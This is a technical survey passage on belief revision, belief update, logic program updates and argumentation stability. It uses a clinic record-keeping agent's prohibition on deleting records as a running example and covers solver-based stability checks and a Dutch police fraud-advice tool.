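Baltag and Smets also studied beliefs that only false information can remove, which they call safe. Demey (2010), in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, gives the exact definition: an agent safely believes q if q is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out and considers at least as plausible as the actual one. The actual world is one of these worlds, so a safe belief is always true.

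A belief q survives any true update if q is true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. Learning something true never rules out the actual world, so the most plausible remaining worlds are at least as plausible as the actual one. Since q is true in all of those, the agent still believes q. Conversely, suppose q is false in some world v that is at least as plausible as the actual world. If the agent then learns, truthfully, that the actual world is one of these two, v will be among the most plausible remaining worlds, and the agent will stop believing q.

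Whether f is safe in the clinic's original ranking depends on which world is actual. If it is w1, no world is more plausible, so f is safe. If it is w3, perhaps because r1 is a duplicate under a legal hold, the agent's belief in f is true but not safe, because f is false in the more plausible w2. If the agent then learns, accurately, that r1 is a duplicate, it gives up f and wrongly concludes that it may delete the record.

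Radical upgrade with f prevents this. Once every f-world ranks above every world where f is false, f is safe whenever it is true, in w3 as well as w1. An engineer can check this from the ranking without knowing which world is actual. With the original ranking, the engineer would have to know the facts about r1, and the agent can't tell whether f is safe by examining its own beliefs.

*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) notes that if an agent cannot compare some worlds with the actual one, a safe belief must also be true in those worlds. An agent that declines to rank unfamiliar cases will therefore have fewer safe beliefs.

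### Normally and presumably

In *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996), Frank Veltman asks which sentences, because of their meaning, remain accepted when new information arrives. He uses "update" for any change a sentence makes to an information state, even when the world has stayed the same. In the simplest version, the state is the set of possible worlds not yet ruled out, and learning a sentence f removes the worlds in which f is false. A sentence is accepted in a state if learning it would not change that state. A sentence is persistent if, whenever it is accepted in a state, it is also accepted in every state with more information.

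A state accepts "r1 might be a duplicate" if d is true in at least one open world. Unlike plain facts, this statement is not persistent, for the same reason as statements of knowledge and ignorance in Ground S5.

To handle defaults, Veltman adds an order that ranks worlds by how normal they are. "Normally f" changes this order so that no world where f is false counts as at least as normal as one where f is true. "Presumably f" doesn't change the order, but tests whether f is true in all the most normal open worlds. Veltman also gives rules for exceptions, such as "if d, then normally not f".

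Suppose the clinic's agent accepts both "normally f" and this exception. The most normal world is w1, which conforms to both, so the agent also accepts "presumably f". When it learns d, only w2 and w3 remain possible. The exception makes w2 more normal than w3, so the agent stops accepting "presumably f". It still accepts "normally f", because learning d eliminated worlds without changing the normality order. New defaults can add distinctions to this order but cannot remove any, so "normally f" is persistent.

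Casini and Meyer reach a similar result for consequence relations between sets of defaults. For a broad class of these relations, they identify the largest part that is monotonic, meaning that adding defaults never removes anything from it. This part consists of the defaults that follow from the given ones by the rules of preferential reasoning alone. If the clinic's engineer proves in this way that deleting records is normally forbidden, the proof still holds after any new default is added. But the engineer can't conclude from it whether the agent may delete r1, because that depends on what the agent has learned about r1.

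## Updating when the world or the rules have changed

Revision corrects an agent's beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. A record-keeping agent also needs update, which changes its beliefs when the world has changed, for instance because somebody has destroyed a file. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), database researchers had studied such changes in the 1980s, and Katsuno and Mendelzon clarified in 1991 how update differs from revision. For a verifier, the main difference is that an update can remove a belief that the new information does not contradict.

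### Two valves

Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two valves is open, but not which. It considers two worlds possible, one with only valve 1 open and one with only valve 2 open. Then it learns that valve 1 is open.

If nobody has touched the valves, the agent should revise its beliefs. The new information is compatible with them, so it only rules out the world where valve 1 is closed. In the remaining world, valve 2 is closed, so the agent still believes that the valves are not both open.

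If somebody has just made sure that valve 1 is open, the agent should update, which means changing each world separately and as little as possible. The world where valve 1 was already open stays as it is. In the other world, valve 1 opens and valve 2 stays open. The agent is left with two worlds and now considers it possible that both valves are open.

Winslett's operator gives "as little as possible" an exact meaning. It rules out a new world if another world also fits the new information and differs from the old world on a proper subset of the same facts. For example, if opening valve 1 alone fits the new information, the operator rules out the world in which valve 1 opens and valve 2 also closes. Leite and Slota (2021), in *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs*, call this operator the most influential instance of Katsuno and Mendelzon's framework.

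Suppose the clinic's agent knows that exactly one of two copies of a scan is marked for deletion. If it is then told that somebody has since marked copy 1, it can't rule out that both are now marked, so the clinic could lose the scan.

### The postulates that differ

Update shares Success, Extensionality and Superexpansion with revision. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, restate the other postulates for belief sets. With K ◇ p for the update of K by p, the two operations compare as follows:

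| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| When the input removes nothing | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p ∈ K, then K ◇ p = K |
| When the result is consistent | If p is consistent | If both K and p are consistent |
| How results for different inputs relate | Subexpansion | If q ∈ K ◇ p and p ∈ K ◇ q, then K ◇ p = K ◇ q. If K settles every question, K ◇ (p ∨ q) ⊆ Cn((K ◇ p) ∪ (K ◇ q)) |
| How several possible worlds combine | No such postulate | If K is consistent, K ◇ p contains exactly what holds after updating every world compatible with K |

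Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies the update postulates exactly when each world has its own ranking of possible successors, which places the world itself strictly first and may leave some successors incomparable. Revision instead uses a single ranking for the whole belief set.

An engineer using revision has to recheck a prohibition only when new information contradicts a belief, whereas with update, anything new that the agent did not already believe is a reason to recheck. Update also can't repair contradictory beliefs, because an agent that holds them believes every p, so by the first row of the table no update changes its beliefs.

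Update is easier to verify than revision in one respect. Suppose an engineer shows that an agent with beliefs K would still believe f after an update by d. An agent that believes all of K and more considers only some of the same worlds possible. Since f holds after the update in each of those worlds, this agent would also still believe f. Under revision, the engineer has to recheck such a conditional prohibition even after the agent receives information compatible with K.

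### What an integrity constraint assumes

An engineer can restore "not both open" by making it an integrity constraint, so that the agent considers only worlds where it holds. From the world where only valve 2 is open, the agent can then reach only the world where valve 1 is open and valve 2 is closed. Both starting worlds now lead to that world.

But the agent now believes that opening valve 1 closes valve 2. This is correct if a linkage shuts one valve whenever the other opens. If an inspector happened to find one valve open, or if the constraint is an instruction to staff, valve 2 may still be open. The same constraint on the clinic's scans makes the agent believe that marking copy 1 unmarks copy 2. If the filing software doesn't do that, the clinic can lose both copies while its agent believes one is safe.

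A different mechanism might keep valve 1 from opening while valve 2 is open. Standard update cannot represent this because it assumes that the reported change can happen from every possible world. The credibility-limited updates that Aravanis and Koutras discuss restrict which worlds can be reached from each world. One version discards any world from which the reported change is impossible, so the agent concludes that valve 1 was already the open one. If the agent had been certain that valve 2 was open, it would have no possible worlds left, and every safety property would hold vacuously. Another version leaves such a world unchanged. The agent then keeps its original two worlds and still believes that the valves are not both open, but it doesn't fully accept the report about valve 1.

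Aravanis and Koutras add a version in which the agent can accept part of the new information. Their example is a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can still move it, so the agent accepts only the instruction to move it.

### Fixed rules and changing facts

A natural way to protect a prohibition is to exempt it from change. *Belief Revision Revisited* (2005) separates an agent's observations, which new information can invalidate, from domain axioms, which the agent assumes are always true. Borgwardt and Nhu, in *Coherence Update Semantics for Horn DL-Lite through Stratified Datalog¬ Rewriting*, likewise hold general axioms fixed while updates insert and withdraw facts. An update is compatible with the axioms if it meets two conditions:

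- The inserted facts are consistent with the axioms.
- The inserted facts and the axioms together do not entail anything the update withdraws.

Neither condition depends on the facts already stored, so an engineer can check an update in advance. A compatible update has exactly one result for any consistent starting point. To ensure this, the designer ranks the conditions of each axiom. For example, an axiom might say that a record is deletable if it is both expired and released. If somebody withdraws deletable(r1), the ranking determines whether the agent drops expired(r1) or released(r1).

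Making the rule unchangeable does not protect r1, however. Suppose an agent has the exceptionless axiom that deleting any record is forbidden, and the stored fact record(r1). A request to withdraw forbidden(r1) is compatible, because it inserts nothing. The agent can't change the axiom, so it has to withdraw record(r1). It still has the prohibition, but it no longer knows that r1 is a record.

Default rules provide another way to satisfy such a request. Sakama and Inoue, in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*, translate changes to derived conclusions into changes to the underlying facts, which may mean adding facts as well as removing them. If a knowledge base implies that the bird Opus flies, and someone notices that Opus no longer flies, the agent may assume that Opus has a broken wing. The clinic's agent could likewise withdraw forbidden(r1) by assuming duplicate(r1),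 although nobody has reported a duplicate. A designer who keeps the rules fixed should therefore also refuse updates that target derived conclusions directly.

### Why updating the answer sets is not enough

Applying Winslett's method to each answer set of the old program, as Alferes and Pereira proposed in 1996, is not enough when the rules themselves can change. Leite and Slota give the example of an agent that goes to a restaurant if it has money and goes home otherwise. After a robbery, the agent has no money but still plans to go to the restaurant, because the update did not mention restaurants.

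In the clinic, this could leave the last copy of a record unprotected. Suppose r1 is a known duplicate, so the answer set is {record(r1), duplicate(r1), exempt(r1)}. Then somebody destroys the other copy, and an update removes duplicate(r1). The smallest change leaves {record(r1), exempt(r1)}, so r1 is still exempt even though it is no longer a duplicate.

The method keeps a prohibition derived from the original program until an update forces it to change, but it does the same for permissions. For example, if the answer set is {record(r1), forbidden(r1)} and the agent learns duplicate(r1), forbidden(r1) stays.

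### Causal rejection

Later methods keep the rules and recompute the conclusions. In 1998, Leite and Pereira proposed the central principle, causal rejection, under which a newer rule overrides an older one that it directly contradicts. The older rule stays in the program because the conflict may arise only in some cases. For example, one law may let institutions sign small contracts without a public offer, and a later law may deny this to foundations with overdue tax returns. The first law still applies to most institutions.

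Eiter, Fink and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Evolving Nonmonotonic Knowledge Bases*, define the answer sets of a sequence of programs P0, P1, …, Pn. No answer set may contain both p and ¬p. The test for a guess S works backwards:

1. Keep every rule in the newest program, Pn.
2. Go through the older programs from newest to oldest. Reject a rule if a newer rule that has not itself been rejected has the opposite head, and the bodies of both rules are true in S.
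3. Pool the remaining rules. S is an answer set of the sequence if it is an answer set of this pool.

Their example has three stages:

```
P0:  b ← not a
     a
P1:  ¬a
     c
P2:  ¬c
```

P0 alone has the answer set {a}, because a blocks the rule for b. After P1, the fact ¬a overrides a. Nothing else yields a, so "not a" is true and b follows, giving {¬a, b, c}. After P2, ¬c overrides c, and the answer set is {¬a, b, ¬c}.

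If a means that r1 is exempt and b means that deleting r1 is forbidden, P0 consists of the clinic's default rule and an exemption. P1 cancels the exemption, which brings the prohibition into force, and P2 does not affect it. A later program could remove b by adding the fact a, which would override ¬a and block the rule for b again, or by adding the fact ¬b, which would override that rule directly, whether or not r1 is exempt. Causal rejection therefore leaves a prohibition in P0 as open to exceptions as before and also lets any newer rule with the opposite head defeat it.

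The prohibition can also return, because the agent keeps the overridden rules. Suppose P1 lifts the prohibition on deleting any record under an erasure order and includes the fact that r1 is under one. If P2 then adds the fact that the order no longer applies, the rule in P1 stops overriding the original prohibition, and the agent again must not delete r1. Eiter and colleagues illustrate this with a television that goes off during a power failure and comes back on when the failure ends.

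This requires the agent to keep its update history. Eiter and colleagues show that merging two programs before applying a third can give a different result from applying all three in sequence. For example, suppose one program contains both a and ¬a, and the next contains a. The full sequence has an answer set, but if the agent first merges the contradictory program into its predecessor, the later a can no longer resolve the contradiction.

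### Postulates that rule updates violate

Eiter and colleagues test causal rejection against the postulates for both revision and update. Success holds, and so do Inclusion and Superexpansion if the vocabulary is finite. Most of the others fail, and the clinic's programs show why this matters:

- Vacuity fails, as does the update postulate that already believed information changes nothing. When the agent stores the derived conclusion logged in the stored-log program, no rules conflict, so causal rejection does nothing and the prohibition stops being a sceptical consequence.
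- Consistency fails in both forms. The clumsy flagging rule still leaves the program with no answer set when the agent learns disputed(r9), because no newer rule contradicts it.
- Extensionality fails. A program that derives forbidden(r1) by the default rule and one that stores it as a fact can have the same answer set. If the agent learns duplicate(r1), only the program that stores the fact keeps the prohibition.
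- Darwiche and Pearl's postulate about corrections fails. If somebody enters duplicate(r1) by mistake, the later fact ¬duplicate(r1) restores the prohibition. But the constraint "← duplicate(r1)" leaves no answer set, because a constraint has no head and so cannot override the mistaken entry.

Only one of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates holds. Under that postulate, if q is compatible with the agent's beliefs after it learns p, then q is also compatible with its beliefs after it learns q and then p.

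Causal rejection violates right weakening as well as cautious monotony. Right weakening is the principle that an agent that believes something also believes whatever follows from it. For instance, an agent that knows of an exemption can believe the rule "forbidden unless exempt" without believing the prohibition, even though the rule on its own yields the prohibition.

An engineer therefore can't infer from any general postulate that a prohibition in P0 will hold after an update, and has to examine the actual rules, including how they are written. Eiter and colleagues report that nearly all their proofs and counterexamples also apply to the main alternative, dynamic logic programming, so these failures aren't specific to one definition.

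### Dynamic logic programming

Alferes and colleagues developed dynamic logic programming from 1998. It also uses causal rejection, and it gives the same results at all three stages of the example above. It differs in three ways:

- A rule may have a default negation as its head, so that an update can state "not p".
- A rejected rule can still reject older rules.
- The agent may assume "not p" by default only if no rule in the sequence, rejected or not, has the head p and a true body.

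The negated heads let an update withdraw a statement without asserting its opposite. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (Slota, Baláž and Leite, 2014) repeats Leite's example of an agent at a railway crossing. The agent waits if it knows that a train is coming, crosses if it knows that none is, and listens if it knows neither. After a train passes, the update "¬train" would make the agent cross, possibly in front of another train, while the update "not train" would make it listen.

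Either kind of update to exempt(r1) restores the prohibition under the clinic's default rule, but the difference matters for a permission. Suppose the clinic may delete r1 only when it knows that the record is not under a legal hold. When one hold ends, the update should be "not hold(r1)", since the record may be under another hold.

Slota and colleagues also consider two sensors that contradict each other. In the clinic, one register might list r1 as exempt and another as not exempt, so the program has no answer set. If a clerk finds the first entry faulty and withdraws it with "not exempt(r1)", the program should have an answer set again. An earlier treatment of ¬ in dynamic logic programming does not restore one, but Slota and colleagues' version does.

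### Updates that add no information

A tautology is a rule whose head also appears in its body, such as a ← a. It is true in every world, so Leite and Slota argue that it cannot indicate a change and that adding it should have no effect. The update postulates guarantee this in classical logic, but many methods for updating rules do not.

If P2 in the three-stage example is replaced with a ← a, {¬a, b, c} is still an answer set under the definition by Eiter and colleagues, but {a, c} is now one too. If a is true, the tautology's body is true, so the tautology rejects ¬a in P1. A rejected rule can't reject others, so the original fact a in P0 applies again. The prohibition b is no longer a sceptical consequence, although the update contained no information.

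Dynamic logic programming avoids this because ¬a still rejects the original a even after the tautology rejects ¬a. The only rule left to support a is a ← a, which is circular. Eiter and colleagues instead prefer answer sets that reject older rules over those that reject newer ones. Their approach selects {¬a, b, c} in this example, but it makes reasoning harder by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

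Dynamic logic programming has trouble with other tautologies. Slota and colleagues give a program about day, night and stars, which can be put in the clinic's terms:

```
forbidden ← not deletable
deletable ← not forbidden
cleared ← deletable, not disputed
not cleared
```

The first two rules allow either deletable or forbidden. Choosing deletable makes the file cleared, which contradicts the last line, so the only answer set is {forbidden}. The update then adds the rule cleared ← cleared. In the guess {deletable, cleared}, this rule overrides "not cleared", and the third rule supports cleared. The guess becomes an answer set, and the agent may delete the file.

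The refined semantics, which Alferes and colleagues published in 2005, changes one condition so that a rule can also reject a conflicting rule in its own program. In the guess {deletable, cleared}, "not cleared" now rejects the third rule. The update also rejects "not cleared", but only cleared ← cleared is left to support cleared. The guess therefore fails, and {forbidden} remains the only answer set.

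Leite and Slota call this change a technical trick with little intuitive basis, but an equivalent definition explains it better. This definition assigns levels to statements and lets one rule override another only if the overriding rule's head has a higher level than everything in its body. A tautology can never override another rule because its head also appears in its body.

The refined semantics also prevents a tautological update from hiding a contradiction. If P0 contains both forbidden(r1) and ¬forbidden(r1), it has no answer set, which is a useful warning that the rules need investigation. Updating P0 with the tautology ¬forbidden(r1) ← ¬forbidden(r1) resolves the conflict in favour of deletion under the other definitions, but under the refined semantics the program still has no answer set.

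Eiter and colleagues consider tautologies rare in practice and easy to remove. Leite and Slota point out that removing them does not solve the whole problem, because several rules can form a circle in which they support only each other. For example, neither cleared ← released nor released ← cleared is a tautology, but together they give no independent reason to believe either statement. The refined semantics handles such circles too.

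It does not neutralise updates that carry information. Suppose P0 contains record(r1) and the exceptionless rule forbidden(r1) ← record(r1), and a later program adds:

not record(r1) ← not forbidden(r1)

This means that if deleting r1 is not forbidden, r1 is not a record. All the definitions now allow both the empty answer set and {record(r1), forbidden(r1)}, as a similar example by Leite and Slota shows. In the empty answer set, deleting r1 is not forbidden, so the later rule overrides the fact that r1 is a record, and without that fact nothing yields the prohibition. Even a prohibition without exceptions can therefore stop being a sceptical consequence when later rules can override the facts it depends on.

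Leite and Slota report two results that limit how much the choice of definition matters. First, every answer set under the refined semantics is also one under dynamic logic programming, and every answer set under dynamic logic programming is also one under the definition by Eiter and colleagues. A prohibition proved under Eiter and colleagues' definition therefore holds under all three, as long as an answer set remains. Second, all three definitions give the same answer sets if the pooled rules are acyclic, meaning that one can assign levels so that every rule's head is higher than everything in its body. The clinic's original program is acyclic, so if an engineer rejects any update that would create a cycle, neither tautologies nor the circular rule about records can cancel the prohibition, though a plain exception or a newer rule with the opposite head still can.

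## Checking a conclusion against every fact that could be learned

If nothing limits what an agent may learn, only the classical consequences of its premises are certain to survive. But a record-keeping agent learns a narrow range of facts, such as that a record is archived or is a duplicate. If its designers list these facts, an engineer can check a prohibition against every combination of them before the agent learns any.

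### One query for all additions

A list of n facts has 2^n subsets, so 30 facts already give more than a billion possible additions. An answer set solver, which is software that searches for answer sets, can cover all of them in a single query. The engineer writes a free choice {p} for each addable fact p. It means that an answer set may include p or omit it, and it abbreviates two rules that block each other:

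```
p ← not omitted_p
omitted_p ← not p
```

Suppose the clinic's agent might learn duplicate(r1), archived(r1) and audited(r1). The query is:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
{duplicate(r1)}
{archived(r1)}
{audited(r1)}
← forbidden(r1)
```

The last line eliminates every answer set that contains forbidden(r1). Any answer set that remains is a counterexample, and it includes the facts that cancel the prohibition. If none remains, the prohibition still holds after every addition from the list, provided that the program still has an answer set after each one.

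The query covers every subset F of the list. The free choices can select exactly F, and the selected facts then support conclusions just as if somebody had stored them. The solver still has to find an ordinary answer set of the clinic's program plus F, so before the last line eliminates any, the query's answer sets correspond to those of all eight possible programs. The solver does not have to check these programs one by one. Once it derives that no counterexample omits duplicate(r1), it can skip all four subsets that omit it.

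In the worst case the search still takes a long time. The problem belongs to coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof that a prohibition does not survive consists of an addition F and a set M that lacks the prohibition. To check it, a computer forms the reduct, derives its conclusions and compares them with M. Ordinary sceptical inference is in coNP for the same reason, but its proof consists of M alone. The free choices add F to the proof but keep the problem in coNP, because "for every addition and every answer set" is still a single "for every". This holds for programs without variables or disjunction. If rules may have heads such as "p or q", checking M becomes a coNP problem, and both problems become harder.

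The clinic's program is locally stratified, so a computer can find its one answer set in polynomial time. But checking whether a conclusion of such a program survives every possible addition of facts is coNP-complete, because choosing which facts to add can encode the search for truth values that satisfy any given logical formula.

### The clinic's eight additions

The clinic's query has four counterexamples:

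| Other facts added | Without duplicate(r1) | With duplicate(r1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | forbidden | not forbidden |
| archived(r1) | forbidden | not forbidden |
| audited(r1) | forbidden | not forbidden |
| archived(r1), audited(r1) | forbidden | not forbidden |

A solver may return a counterexample that includes archived(r1), which is irrelevant to the failure. The engineer can ask for a counterexample with as few added facts as possible, which contains only duplicate(r1). If the agent cannot record duplicates, the engineer can remove that fact from the list, and the prohibition then holds under all four remaining additions.

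The query also finds failures that disappear when the agent learns more. For example, in the version of the program that treats uncorrected copies as duplicates, the query finds the failure caused by copyOf(r1, r7), which disappears once the agent learns corrected(r1).

### Additions that leave no answer set

The query does not report additions that leave the program with no answer set, because they cannot produce a counterexample. Suppose the program contains the clumsy rule for flagging disputed records, and the addable facts are archived(r1), audited(r1) and disputed(r9). The four additions that include disputed(r9) have no answer set. The other four keep the prohibition, so the solver finds no counterexample.

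The engineer has to check separately whether some addition leaves the program with no answer set. Applying the test with `absurd`, a statement that no rule derives, to the combined query does not reveal such an addition here, because the four sound additions still have answer sets without `absurd`. The separate check is generally harder, because a proof must show that every guess M fails for the chosen F. If the list of additions is short, the engineer can run the solver once per addition. If the program is locally stratified and has no constraints, no run is necessary, because every addition then has exactly one answer set.

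Some additions are meant to leave the program without an answer set. A constraint may rule out additions in which r1 is both an original and a duplicate, because the filing software never accepts both entries. The engineer then has to separate these impossible additions from the ones that expose a faulty rule.

### Arguments and grounded semantics

Argumentation theory studies the same kind of survival under the name of stability: a claim is stable if no further information can change its status. The theory's basic model, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. For the clinic there might be three:

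- A: r1 is a record, so deleting it is forbidden.
- B: r1 is a duplicate, so the prohibition does not apply. B attacks A.
- C: a doctor has corrected r1, so it no longer counts as a duplicate. C attacks B.

Grounded semantics first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and rejects every argument they attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. With all three arguments present, C is accepted, B is rejected, and A is accepted because C defends it. Without C, only B is accepted.

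If two arguments attack each other and no third argument defends either one, the grounded extension excludes both. This makes the semantics cautious. It also avoids the problem of missing answer sets, because every framework has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty. If an addition causes a deadlock, the prohibition therefore counts as lost instead of vacuously preserved.

In *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, Mailly and Rossit (2020) represent all possible futures in one framework, much as the free choices do. They start from a fixed "universe" of arguments and attacks. The arguments already put forward are certain, so every future includes them, along with some of the remaining, uncertain arguments. An argument is stable if it is accepted in every future or in none.

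### The police system

The Netherlands Police uses stability to decide when to stop asking questions. When someone fills in a form to report online trade fraud, a program extracts facts from the complaint and checks whether the claim of fraud is stable. The program asks further questions until the claim is stable, then gives advice. The person can still file a report against that advice. The tool has been in use since September 2019, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020) puts the number of complaints at 40,000 a year.

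Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, illustrate the check with rules about a suspicious web shop. ASPIC+ is a system for building arguments out of rules:

```
similarUrl ⇒ typosquatting
typosquatting ⇒ deception
tooCheap ⇒ deception
trusted ⇒ ¬deception
```

Typosquatting means using a misspelling of a popular shop's web address. A shop is trusted if a trustmark company has registered its address. No rule outranks another. The facts that can be added are the four conditions on the left and their negations, but a condition and its negation cannot both be added. Arguments that consist of an observed fact cannot be attacked.

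A claim has one of four statuses. It is unsatisfiable if there is no argument for it, and defended if at least one of its arguments is in the grounded extension. It is out if accepted arguments defeat all the arguments for it, and blocked otherwise, such as in a deadlock.

Suppose the only known fact is that the address resembles that of a popular shop. The first two rules give an argument for deception, and nothing attacks it, so deception is defended. But it is not stable. If an investigator finds that the address is not a misspelling, the argument fails and deception is out. If the shop turns out to be trusted, there are arguments on both sides and deception is blocked. Each of the three open questions may be answered yes, answered no or left unanswered, which makes 27 possible futures. Deception is defended in 14 of them, blocked in 7 and out in 6.

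If the shop is not trusted and the typosquatting is confirmed, deception is defended in every remaining future, because no later fact can contradict either of these answers. The clinic's prohibition would also be stable once a clerk found that r1 is not a duplicate, if that finding prevented anyone from entering duplicate(r1) later. This assumes the finding is right, just as the police system treats its observations as certain.

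A claim can be stable even when no single argument for it is. In another example by Odekerken and colleagues, a web shop presents itself as old, has a page on a review site and has few reviews. If it was registered recently, it is suspect because it misrepresents its age. If not, it is suspect because an established shop should have more reviews. The shop is suspect in every future but for different reasons, as with a floating conclusion. A test that checks for one argument accepted in every future would miss that the claim is stable. Such a test would never wrongly report a claim as stable, because if an argument is accepted in every future, so is its conclusion.

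### Which missing facts matter

When a claim is not yet stable, a system needs to know which questions are worth asking. A fact is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of additions that makes the claim stable with the desired status. There are two such sets for "deception is defended" in the web-shop example:

- typosquatting and ¬trusted
- tooCheap and ¬trusted

So all three facts are relevant, while ¬tooCheap is not, because it never helps to establish deception.

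A set of rules can generate exponentially many arguments, but an algorithm that works directly with the rules can find the status of a claim in polynomial time. Odekerken and colleagues prove that checking stability is coNP-complete and that checking relevance is complete for Σ2P, the class one level higher. Solving a Σ2P problem means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. For relevance, the choice is a set of facts to add, and the replies are the facts that somebody might add afterwards.

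To check stability, they give a solver free choices and a constraint, as in the clinic's query. Relevance needs a series of queries. To test whether a fact q is relevant, the algorithm proposes a consistent set of facts that contains q, and then does the following:

1. It checks whether the claim is stable given that set. If not, the solver returns a larger set in which the claim lacks the desired status. No subset of that larger set can make the claim stable, so the algorithm discards them all and proposes another set.
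2. If the claim is stable, the algorithm removes q and checks again. If the claim is no longer stable, q is relevant.
3. If the claim is stable without q, the same is true of every larger set, so the algorithm discards those and continues.

If it runs out of sets, q is irrelevant.

### Run times

Odekerken and colleagues tested the method on the police's own fraud rules, which comprise 43 rules and 60 statements (counting negations), 30 of them addable. They drew 351 sets of known facts at random from the addable ones. They also generated larger rule sets, with 75 test cases for each size. Mean times for checking the stability of every statement were as follows, where "earlier" refers to a faster-growing but inexact polynomial algorithm:

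| Rule set | Earlier method | Exact method | Exact method with ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 60 statements | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Generated, 500 statements | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Generated, 2,500 statements | 20.2 s | 0.4 s | 180.1 s |
| Generated, 5,000 statements | 82.3 s | 1.0 s | solved only 25 of 75 cases |

The earlier method is sound but incomplete, meaning that every claim it reports as stable is stable, but it misses some stable claims. It mislabelled 69 of 1,689 claims (about 4%) in the police data and 109 of 714,431 in the generated data. In a safety check, this error is less harmful than the reverse, because it leads an engineer to investigate a secure prohibition rather than trust one that a listed fact could cancel. The exact method makes neither error and was faster on the large rule sets, so there is little reason to use the earlier method, at least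 when no rule outranks another.

Checking whether a fact is relevant takes longer than checking stability. Testing one fact against the police rules took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. On generated rule sets without rankings, the algorithm solved every case with up to 90 statements, but only 13 of 75 cases with 150 statements within the ten-minute limit. It also slows down when few facts are known, because more combinations remain possible. The police rules are unusually easy to handle because they form a tree-like structure without cycles. A clinic with a few dozen facts that could be added could probably check stability routinely, but it might have to wait to learn which facts matter.

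In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) ask which uncertain arguments or attacks must be settled before it is certain whether a given set of arguments is an extension. They call a piece of information relevant if it is needed on some route to a settled answer, and strongly relevant if it is needed on every route. In the web-shop example, ¬trusted belongs to both minimal sets, while typosquatting and tooCheap are alternatives, so it makes sense to ask about trust first. Xiong and Zhang find polynomial-time tests for both notions under several semantics, but not under grounded semantics, where deciding whether a set is the extension requires following chains of defence through the whole framework.

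### Adding one argument

Sometimes an engineer can tell that a new argument is harmless without running a solver. Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2010), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study what happens when a new argument Z arrives together with its attacks. Under grounded semantics they prove two useful conditions:

- If Z attacks no accepted argument, every accepted argument remains accepted.
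- An accepted argument X remains accepted if no chain of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from Z to X, even if Z attacks other accepted arguments.

The first condition works because an accepted argument then has the same attackers as before, and the arguments that defended it remain. The same reasoning applies to several new arguments at once, as long as none of them attacks an accepted one. In the second condition, odd chains matter because an attack on an attacker is a defence. In the clinic's example, C is two steps from A, so adding C cannot stop A from being accepted.

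Adding a single argument can also leave no argument accepted. Suppose A, an argument for keeping r1, attacks B, an argument for deleting it, and nothing attacks A. If a new argument Z attacks A, and B attacks Z, the three form a cycle. Each then has an attacker and none has an accepted defender, so the grounded extension is empty. Cayrol and colleagues show that adding Z empties a nonempty grounded extension exactly when Z attacks every previously unattacked argument and something attacks Z.

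The first condition is weaker under preferred semantics, which can have several extensions. A preferred extension is a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together counter every attack on them. If Z attacks no member of any preferred extension, each old extension is still part of a new one, but additional extensions may appear. Suppose A and C attack each other, and C has a second attacker B, which also attacks itself. C has no defence against B, so {A} is the only preferred extension. If Z attacks B, both {A, Z} and {C, Z} are extensions, and A is no longer in all of them, although Z did not attack it. Storing a derived conclusion in the log cancelled the prohibition in the same way, by creating a second answer set. Cayrol and colleagues show that this cannot happen in frameworks where no argument indirectly both attacks and defends the same argument.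 In these frameworks, an argument that belongs to every extension still does after Z is added, if Z does not attack it.

These tests need care when the agent learns facts, because one fact can add several arguments. Odekerken and colleagues describe a traveller who can go by train or by bicycle. It is April, so there is probably no snow, which is a reason to cycle. Learning that it will snow defeats that argument, but it also adds an argument against the train, because snow usually stops the trains. Both arguments rest on the same fact, so the traveller can't learn one without the other. If an engineer adds only the first to the analysis, the result will favour the train. An engineer should therefore list the facts that the agent might learn and derive the arguments from them, as the solver does.

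### Facts missing from the list

A successful check covers only the listed facts. If the clinic's engineer had listed only archived(r1) and audited(r1), the solver would have found no counterexample, but the agent could still have learned duplicate(r1) later.

For a fixed program, the engineer can build the list from the rules instead of guessing what the agent will come across. The engineer starts with forbidden, adds the predicates in the bodies of the rules that derive it, and repeats this for each added predicate. In the clinic's program this gives record, exempt and duplicate. No fact about archiving or audits can affect the prohibition, so the engineer could have left both off the list. In programs with constraints or circular rules, the engineer also has to include the predicates in those rules, because they help determine which answer sets exist.

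A list built this way may be too broad. It includes exempt(r1) as a bare fact, which cancels the prohibition immediately, even if the agent can only derive exemptions and never record them. The engineer then has to decide which additions are impossible, and wrongly excluding a possible one makes the check too lenient again.

A list of possible facts based on today's records also omits facts about records that do not exist yet. For example, if r1 can be a copy of any record, the list omits copyOf(r1, r950) when r950 has not been created. Adding a stand-in name for a future record often solves this, because the rules apply in the same way to every unnamed record. Rules that link several new records may need several stand-ins.

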